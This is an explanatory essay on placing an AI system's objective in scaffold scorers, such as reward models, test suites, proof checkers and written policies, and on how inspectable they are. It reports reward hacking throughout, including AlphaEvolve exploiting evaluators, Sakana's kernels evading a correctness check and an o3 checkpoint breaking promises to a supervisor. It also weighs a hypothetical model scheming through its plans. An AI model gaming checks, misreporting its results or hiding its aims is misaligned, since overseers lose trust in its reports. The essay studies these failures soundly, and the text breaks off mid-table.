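# Inspecting and correcting an objective held in the scaffold rather than in the weights

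## Where a language model system can keep its objective

A large language model is a neural network that takes a prompt and produces text. Its behaviour depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Its output varies from run to run, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Many systems use this variation by drawing several replies to the same prompt and having separate software choose which one the user sees.

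A language model's scaffold is the code, prompts and auxiliary models around it, which determine how the system calls the model and which outputs it uses. The generator is the language model that proposes candidate outputs. A scorer is any component outside the generator that rates these candidates, such as a set of software tests or a second neural network. A selection rule uses the ratings to choose an output, usually the one rated highest.

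A chatbot without a scorer has no objective written down in the running system. Its outputs may well tend towards something, but that tendency lies in the weights, where nobody can simply read it. Adding a scorer puts an objective in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. The case for building systems this way is that such an objective is easier to audit, replace and correct than a goal implicit in trained weights.

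### One best-of-n call

The simplest arrangement is best-of-n. The scaffold sends the prompt *x* to the generator *n* times and collects independent replies *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. It passes each reply, with the prompt, to the scorer, which returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ). The scaffold then returns only the reply with the highest score. The weights don't change during the call, and the generator doesn't receive the scores.

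Suppose a customer asks a shop's website assistant whether she can return a lamp she bought 40 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. The generator produces four replies, and the shop has two scorers to choose from. One is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on comparisons between outputs so that it gives each output a single number. Customers supplied the comparisons for this one by picking the reply they liked better. The other scorer is a language model whose prompt contains the shop's returns policy and an instruction to score each reply from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

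| Candidate reply | Customers' reward model | Model applying the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| "No, returns close after 30 days." | 0.4 | 7 |
| "Returns close after 30 days, but the guarantee covers a faulty lamp. Is yours faulty?" | 1.7 | 9 |
| "Of course! Bring it in whenever suits you." | 2.3 | 1 |
| "Please contact customer services." | −0.8 | 4 |

The customer gets a promise that the shop will not keep if the system uses the reward model, and the reply about the guarantee if it uses the policy scorer. An operator could switch between them by editing one line of configuration, without changing the candidates or any weights in the generator or either scorer. The two scorers' scales are not comparable, but this does not matter because the rule uses only the order of the scores within one column.

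The proxy score is the number a scorer outputs, and true quality is what the scorer's designers wanted it to measure. The reward model gives the cheerful promise the highest proxy score, but the promise's true quality is very poor. If the generator had not produced that promise, the reward model would also have picked the reply about the guarantee. The system's effective objective, which is what its choices as a whole favour, therefore depends on the generator and the selection rule as well as the scorer.

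Drawing 400 replies instead of four would produce more false promises, some more appealing than the one in the table. Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly on the proxy score that true quality falls while the proxy score still rises. Researchers often measure the strength of selection with the KL divergence, which describes how far selection or training has moved the output distribution from the generator's original one. It is expressed in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and is zero when the distribution has not moved.

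Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that recent theoretical papers describe best-of-n as vulnerable to this failure, although it remains in wide use. But when they measure success by win-rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that the chosen reply wins, they find that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal under mild conditions on the generator and the reward model.

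Selection rules also vary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers AlphaCode, an early system for programming problems, which sampled many programs, filtered them by how they behaved when run, and clustered the rest into a small set of submissions. Another method in the survey selects an output through a knockout tournament of pairwise judgments. A third, self-certainty, estimates quality from the generator's own output distribution, without an external reward model. Self-certainty is still a form of best-of-n, but it offers none of the supposed benefits of a separate scorer because the standard for choosing outputs stays in the generator's weights.

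Swapping scorers on a real system is routine. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew 16 replies to each prompt from one generator, using seven existing test sets that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. They ranked the same replies with each of 113 reward models and counted the top-ranked reply as the system's answer. Average results on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. Because the generator stayed the same, the differences in performance came from the scorers.

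### Objectives for training and objectives for use

Reward models, which did not begin as parts of a scaffold, are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons, then adjust the generator's weights so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. RLHF does not use the reward model after training ends. In early 2024, RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert complained in Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* that practitioners see reward models as "intermediate artifacts of the training process" and ignore what they could learn by querying them.

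Best-of-n uses the same kind of reward model as RLHF, but "as a reranker rather than as a training objective", as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) classes it as test-time steering, which pushes outputs towards higher reward by changing how the system runs the model, without further training. Deleting the reward model after RLHF has finished leaves the generator's answers unchanged, whereas a best-of-n system cannot choose among its outputs without its scorer. A single product can contain both kinds of objective, because developers can train a generator with one reward model and then select among its outputs with another.

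The distinction matters when a developer replaces a reward model. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train their generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models built on a different base model from the generator's often failed to improve it, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark. Among the better-matched ones, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Malik and colleagues advise developers who want a reward model for training to use a good one's recipe in their own setup. For best-of-n, they consider the benchmark a usable guide to choosing an existing reward model.

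### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the common description of reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximise reward. If that description were right, an objective used in training would become the trained model's goal, and the difference between the two uses would matter less.

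Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things. He also claims that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than expressing how good an outcome is. He suggests replacing the word with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something desirable.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Every press strengthens the routines that recognise trash and carry it. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but no press has ever strengthened a thought about the button, so the robot has no particular drive to seize it. Although training selects for agents that get high reward, Turner argues that this need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures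 that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward in training, such as a clean floor.

In a note from September 2023, Turner restricts the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", giving PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Model-free algorithms do not plan with a model of how the world responds to actions. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the weights so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely. The essay already sets aside AIXI, an idealised agent from the theory of intelligence, as "explicitly a reward-maximizer" and of no practical relevance.

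Turner's argument does not cover best-of-n. Best-of-n does not update the weights, so reward cannot strengthen anything in them, and we know it pursues a high score without guessing what a network has learned, because a line of code instructs it to take the maximum. It even fits Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. In the lamp example, the reward model led the system to a high-scoring reply that misled the customer, and the system would do the same whenever the samples gave it the opportunity. Turner's argument is therefore no reason to worry less about best-of-n. It does give some support to people who favour the method. If a training reward does not become the model's goal, they can learn little from a carefully written one about what the weights ended up favouring, whereas the scaffold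 applies its scorer on every call.

The argument can be challenged even within model-free training. Suppose a network with memory is shown the rewards it has received so far and trained on a pair of slot machines where the better machine changes from time to time. After training, with its weights frozen, the network can still switch machines after a few failures. The training algorithm did no planning, but it produced a network that tracks reward. Language models raise a further difficulty, and Turner acknowledges in the essay that he has not yet tried to analyse what pretraining changes. The robot in his example begins with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has read about rewards, graders and test scripts before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already reason about the grader, and training can strengthen that reasoning.

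Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. For a late checkpoint, the copy with the task-rewarding grader broke the promise 87% of the time and the copy with the honesty-rewarding grader 9%. For an early checkpoint, the figures were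 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference between its two copies came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

This does not refute Turner's first claim as he put it. Højmark and colleagues measure how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, and they do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim. They also tested only coding environments. But their result shows that a training objective can persist after training ends. A model's weights can encode a belief about its grader that affects its behaviour and that developers cannot read. The researchers' definition of a grader includes monitors in deployment, so a generator in a best-of-n system might tailor its output to the scorer.

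### From proof checkers to reward models

Scorers differ greatly in how much a person can learn by reading them.

The objective is easiest to read in a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The objective consists of those rules and the statement of the theorem. The next easiest to read is a test suite, which runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Anyone who reads code can see what each test checks, but working out what the tests don't cover takes more effort. Both are verifiers, scorers that check a stated condition, and they typically return only pass or fail. If several candidates pass, the selection rule needs another way to choose among them.

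When a model applies a written policy, people can read the policy but not how the model applies it, because that happens inside a neural network. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model critiques and compares replies according to a list of principles. Constitutional AI used the model's judgments as training data. A scaffold can instead use the same kind of text when selecting an output, as the shop did with its returns policy.

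The least readable scorer is the learned reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two replies' scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. What the network has learned to favour is spread over its weights, much as in the generator, but a person can still query it with any text. In his essay for Interconnects, Lambert fed a publicly available reward model a sentence piece by piece. "I love to" scored 2.17, "I love to walk" scored −0.39 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31, and he could not see why the scores changed this way.

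The word "verifier" can mislead here because Lambert, for example, also uses it for a network trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Such a network learns to estimate correctness from examples and contains no statement of the condition an answer must meet, so for inspection, it belongs with reward models.

Objectives that are easier to read cover fewer of the qualities people want in an output. Automatic checks work only where software can settle whether an output is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that even there, they capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out tone, helpfulness and safety. For many of the things people want from a language model, no proof checker or test suite exists, so the choice is between a written policy and a reward model.

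### Three claims and an objection

The case for keeping the objective in the scaffold combines three claims, and a scorer can satisfy one without the others.

An objective is auditable if someone other than its designers can read or query it and learn what it favours well enough to predict its verdicts on new cases. It is replaceable if an operator can substitute another scorer without retraining the generator, and the system's choices then follow the new scorer. It is correctable if the people responsible can fix a wrong verdict without introducing other errors of the same size. The customers' reward model in the lamp example is easy to replace but hard to audit by reading. Its individual errors are also hard to correct, because new training comparisons may shift its scores on unrelated replies. The returns policy is easy to read and edit, but whether an edit has the intended effect depends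 on the model that applies the policy.

One objection to explicitly maximising an objective is that every scorer gives some bad outputs too high a score. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find those outputs, and more often as the search widens. Maximising an objective that people can read, replace and correct may therefore be more dangerous than leaving a vaguer tendency in the weights that no part of the system maximises.

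## Objectives written as checking programs

A checking program's code contains the whole condition an output must meet, so a careful reader can work out which outputs will pass. The reader may still be unable to tell whether those are the outputs the designers wanted, because the designers may never have written down their full intention.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of numbers. She writes a test that runs the function on a few lists and confirms that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list passes, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. She forgot to check that the result contains the same numbers as the input. The test is easy to read, but a reader can find the flaw only by noticing that this check is missing.

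Unlike tests and proof checkers, a score function returns a number, such as a program's running time, so a system can use it to improve an output gradually. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats acceptance by any of these evaluators as strong evidence for a result if the evaluator is reliable. Since 2025, researchers have published much evidence on how reliable such evaluators are.

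### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a score function to search for better programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluation function. The description goes into the generator's prompt. AlphaEvolve can rewrite the program but cannot modify the evaluation function.

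*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the scaffold keeps a population of programs with their scores. It sends some of the better-scoring programs to the generator, which writes altered versions, or mutations. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the higher-scoring programs become the basis for the next mutations. Unlike in best-of-n, each round of scores affects what the generator writes next, so the generator will build later programs from one that scores highly for a bad reason.

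Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the evolving programs are themselves search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and is given that object's score. A single call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of objects, all rated by the same evaluator. If one object in a million exploits a gap in the evaluator, a search of this size will probably find it.

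In one AlphaEvolve experiment, the prompt and the evaluator specified different objectives. The task came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. The prompt told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every *n*, but the evaluator only tested perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all perfect squares, and a program from one such run performed inconsistently on other values. This result would have been easier to predict from the evaluator than from the prompt, which supports the claim that people can learn a system's objective by reading its evaluator.

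### Gaps that the search found

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited defects in the evaluation instead of solving the problem. They describe individual cases, so their paper doesn't show how often this happened.

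One case arose on the first problem they attempted, which asks for a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator multiplied the candidate function by a copy shifted by between 0 and 1, integrated the product numerically, and took the lowest value over all the shifts, relative to the function's total size. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and earned an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, but they say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, which had worked well on related problems. A step function is constant across each step, so it cannot vary irregularly between the points that the evaluator samples.

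Another gap was in the mathematics, although the code worked as intended. The problem was to find how few triangles a graph, a set of points with some pairs joined by edges, can contain when a given share of all possible edges is present. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, a curve giving the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. AlphaEvolve had to approximate this curve by proposing 100 graphs, without being told what the problem was. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

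AlphaEvolve soon reached a smaller area than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid solution. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between the points for two real graphs can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph has. The search had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

The repair replaced the straight lines. As edge density increases, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. The true curve never rises above any of them, so no set of graphs can score better than the correct answer. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged to Razborov's curve.

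Georgiev and colleagues closed some loopholes in advance. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The search might exploit rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units. For another problem, they wrote two evaluators. The fast one used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers and which they describe as leaky. The slower one used exact fractions, but the search calls the evaluator so often that a slow one reduces how much it can explore.

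In a different experiment, the weak component was a language model. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a cheap model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs became efficient at tricking this model into writing out the formula. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted its replies to "yes" and "no", and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the programs from getting the formula this way, but the model often answered incorrectly, particularly for complicated functions, and no rule about the format of its replies could fix that.

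Some mismatches remain even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. The sum-product problem asks how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can produce as the set grows without limit. AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best known general construction, but only at the sizes the evaluator tried. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the sets and concluded that the advantage came from the sets' relatively small size and would disappear as the sets grew. A program can test only finitely many cases, so a mathematician has to judge whether the results extend to the rest.

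### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. A useful kernel has to give the right output and run quickly. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Sakana also released the kernels, and the technical report (corresponding author Lange) described the collection as "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

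Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana's statement of 22 February, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), credited readers such as the X user main_horse with discovering the problem. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The scorer therefore gave high speed scores to kernels whose results it had not properly checked. Sakana revised its reported speed-ups. It also acknowledged that the system might still be cheating, according to an update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

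Sakana had evaluated its system on KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several ways in which generated code has passed the benchmark's checks without doing the work. In one, the kernel does nothing, but an ordinary programming error makes the evaluator read the kernel's "output" from reused memory that already holds a correct result. In another, the generated code calls an existing library routine, or writes a kernel and never uses it. The output is correct and the check works as written, but the check didn't require the new kernel to do the calculation. The lab changed the tasks and the tests in response.

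Sakana's case is evidence against relying on readability alone. People at the company could read the evaluation code but still published the results. Outsiders found the flaw when they ran the kernels and measured them independently.

### How often readable checks were wrong

Exploits reveal individual flaws, but three recent audits of widely used test sets give a better idea of how common flaws are. Developers use these sets to compare models, but a best-of-n system could also use the tests to select outputs, and would then inherit their errors.

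SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, changes the code, and succeeds if the change passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI created the set in 2024 to remove known errors from an earlier version. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

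OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of the same type, and audited it too. In the audit, published in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

The third set, FrontierMath, is a collection of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems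 and removed 12.

| Test set | What reviewers examined | Share found faulty | How long the errors stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 | 18 months after publication |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automated filter | 27.4% of the 731 according to the agent-led review, 34.1% according to the engineers | About 5 months after OpenAI's recommendation |
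| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% | Over 15 months for the 300 main problems, just under a year for the 50 hardest |

The 82 flawed tasks make up 59.4% of those in the second review and about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. The higher rate doesn't apply to the full set, because the review covered tasks that a model often failed, and these are more likely to be flawed. The 16% is a minimum, because the review did not cover the other 362 tasks. The SWE-Bench Pro figures are probably also underestimates, since neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

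Whether some of these count as errors depends on who is judging. Of the same 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers found 249 to be broken and the agent-led review found 200. Different standards may also explain part of the gap between the two reviews of SWE-bench Verified. Other flaws are harder to dispute. In one task from that set, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description given to the model never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

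These two tests reject good work, whereas the evaluators in the AlphaEvolve and Sakana cases accepted bad work. When a system uses a test to select outputs, an overly strict test makes it throw away good candidates, which wastes effort and may leave it with nothing to return. If the test is too lenient, bad candidates get through, and a search for high scores can exploit this. OpenAI's first audit could reveal little about lenient tests because it concentrated on tasks that a model had often failed. The second audit did look for them. In 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the main fault engineers most often chose was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The agent-led review found this to be the main fault in 4.1%. These rates are much lower than the headline figures, but they would still leave many tasks that a search could exploit.

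What a pass means can also change while the test stays the same. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's published release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The tests examined only the finished code, so they could not distinguish a copied solution from an original one.

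### What a proof checker leaves to its readers

Proof checkers seem to avoid most of these problems. A formal proof covers every case its theorem describes, whereas a test tries only some inputs. If the checker works correctly, nobody needs to read the proof to know that the theorem holds. The reader then has to compare the theorem's formal statement with the question people wanted answered.

This is usually a smaller job than checking a proof, but it still leaves room for error. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If someone writes it in formal language and forgets the words "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A system that searches for a proof or a disproof could submit this counterexample, and the checker would correctly accept it, even though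 the system had made no progress on the conjecture.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a proof checker to score AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language and program for writing and checking formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks compare a model's answer with a known one, which open problems don't have. Lean can check a proof without a known answer, but the score is only meaningful if the 68 formal statements match the conjectures.

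Proof checking also requires a formal proof. Georgiev and colleagues obtained one for a construction produced by a program that AlphaEvolve wrote for a geometry problem over finite number systems. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for the construction's size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with sizes they had computed for several cases. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean. In the four-dimensional version, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

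### Patching a checker after an exploit

People wrote all of the faulty checks described above in languages they could read, and experts reviewed many of them before release, but they did not catch enough of the flaws by reading. In the triangle problem and the CUDA case, the flaws came to light when the search produced an output whose score could not be right. Developers can trace such an output through the evaluator to find the step that went wrong.

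Developers can then change that step and leave everything else alone. In the triangle problem, Georgiev and colleagues changed how the evaluator drew lines between points and kept the rest of the experiment the same. Developers can also easily check how a repair affects old candidates by running them through the new version and listing every verdict that changed. A learned reward model has no single line of code to correct. For checking programs, this evidence better supports the claim that explicit objectives can be corrected than the claim that people can audit them by reading.

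A precise repair still depends on someone noticing the problem. In the triangle case, the researchers knew the best possible score from Razborov's theorem. An open problem has no such known limit, so an exploit that raises the score slightly could pass for a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues reduced this risk on one problem by measuring polynomials at a modest number of points during the search and again at more points afterwards. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a related approach to study kernel and algorithm optimisation. It withholds a set of realistic tasks from the agents and uses them to check whether gains on the easier-to-run measure are genuine.

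A surprising result may also mean that the evaluator is right and the researchers are wrong. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to check what they believed was the exact range of coefficients for which an inequality about polynomials holds. The search kept indicating a slightly larger range, and they realized that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They then conjectured two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. If they had instead changed the evaluator to match their expectations, they would have introduced an error.

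Repairs take time and have drawbacks. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who examined the whole benchmark estimates that 15 to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable, and says that a report to the maintainers received no reply. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks. Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, but models' scores on the old and new versions may not be comparable.

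Protecting the evaluator's code from changes does not solve the problem either. Georgiev and colleagues' evaluators gave impossible scores even though AlphaEvolve could not edit them. Agents may also try to learn how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that this was the main aim of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Some developers therefore add a second check for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system with a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. Before a program enters Vesper's database, another AI agent reviews it and rejects it if it exploits the evaluation function. This agent may recognise tricks that the evaluator's programmers did not foresee. But what it counts as an exploit depends partly on a language model's weights, so adding it makes the scorer as a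 whole harder to read.

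## Objectives written in ordinary language

People can usually describe a quality in a sentence or two even when no program can check for it. A developer can put that description in the generator's prompt as a goal to plan towards, or in the prompt of a second model that judges the generator's output, as the shop did with its returns policy.

### Language agents and their stored goals

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that storing goals as text makes AI systems much easier to align. In their usage, a language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files as English sentences. The code passes these sentences to the model, which writes a plan for the agent to act on. Their main example is a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who put such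 agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written backstory, recorded its observations as sentences, and used a model to plan its day. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading residents to vote for him.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that this design eases three problems. One is reward misspecification, which occurs when a reward function fails to express its designer's goal. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such errors come from having to turn a goal into a mathematical function, which is unnecessary for a language agent because its goal can be "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos". Their argument also assumes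 that the language model has enough common sense to distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is right, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a setting with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as well. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then tended to choose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had always occurred together in training, so the agent could not learn from it which one mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that a sentence can separate features that the training data cannot, and that a language model will apply the sentence sensibly in unfamiliar settings. A developer can tell a language agent that shape matters, or that keys are only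 useful for opening chests.

The argument about uninterpretability assumes that the stored sentences state the agent's goals and plans and, through the code, determine what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model inside remains opaque, but they point out that human brains are opaque too, and we still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires.

They expect the benefits to be large. An earlier estimate by Carlsmith implied roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if someone develops it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two illustrative calculations that reduce this to 1.9% or 0.05%. The figures exclude deliberate misuse, which Yum (2024) expects easily controlled agents to increase, an objection that Kirk-Giannini answers in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*

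All three arguments assume that the language model will read a sentence as its writer meant it and then act on that reading. The premise about common sense has held up well, but a model can understand an instruction without following it. For example, the late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested usually broke its promise to a supervisor. Developers also train language models with reward functions, so misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals can affect the model before anyone writes the agent's goal.

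### An agent that stores the opposite of its task

A critic of the paper described an agent whose stored sentences would mislead anyone who read them. The agent's code turns each task into its opposite before saving it and reverses it again on retrieval. If a user asks for a poem about existential risk, the agent stores "Do not write a poem about existential risk" and then writes the poem.

The two philosophers replied that the stored sentences don't need their ordinary meanings, as long as anyone who knows an agent's architecture can recover a translation function, a rule that maps each stored sentence to the goal or plan it stands for. For this agent, the rule is to negate every sentence. A reader who knows the rule learns as much from "Do not write a poem" as from "Write a poem" in an ordinary agent.

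This reply works for the poem agent because the translator is a few lines of code that treat every sentence the same way, so a reader can work out what they will do to a sentence before anyone stores it. In most language agents, the code does little more than put the sentence in a prompt, and the model's weights turn that prompt into a plan. Some translation function exists, but studying the architecture does not reveal it. Developers can only estimate it by trying the sentence in many situations and recording what the agent does. Their estimate may be wrong for a situation they did not try, and they need a new one whenever they change the model.

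Language models learned from text that people wrote, so the ordinary English meaning of an instruction is a good first guess at how a model will interpret it, and a model is unlikely to systematically reverse its instructions. Smaller differences are more plausible, such as a model applying the word "harmful" more widely than the policy's writer would.

A deliberate mistranslation would be harder to detect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, that has developed its own goals and secretly advances them through the plans it writes for a Valentine's Day party. They consider this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. The weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to appear in the agent's readable memory.

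Both reasons are weaker now. Developers train many models to work as agents, and a prompt full of earlier attempts and their results gives a capable model strong evidence that it is part of an agent. The model also doesn't need to store a scheme if it would arrive at the same one from every similar prompt. As a precaution, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a less advanced model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and block any plan that fails. This works only if the grading model can apply a written standard reliably, and several recent studies bear on whether models can.

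### A policy supplied with each call

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each call takes a policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, a model's reply or a whole conversation. The model returns a verdict and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the verdict. For instance, a gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site one on fake reviews.

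Developers more often train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The classifier learns the policy only from the labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer only edits the written policy.

OpenAI uses an internal tool of the same kind, Safety Reasoner, to block unsafe images and videos while its products are generating them. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reproducing human experts' correct judgments on policy-labelling tasks. How it interprets a policy therefore depends partly on those judgments, which affect its weights but do not appear in the policy.

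OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from three tests. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model's labels were right for every policy. The other two tests used public datasets, and their results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that the model was right to flag with the share of items needing a flag that it caught.

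| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
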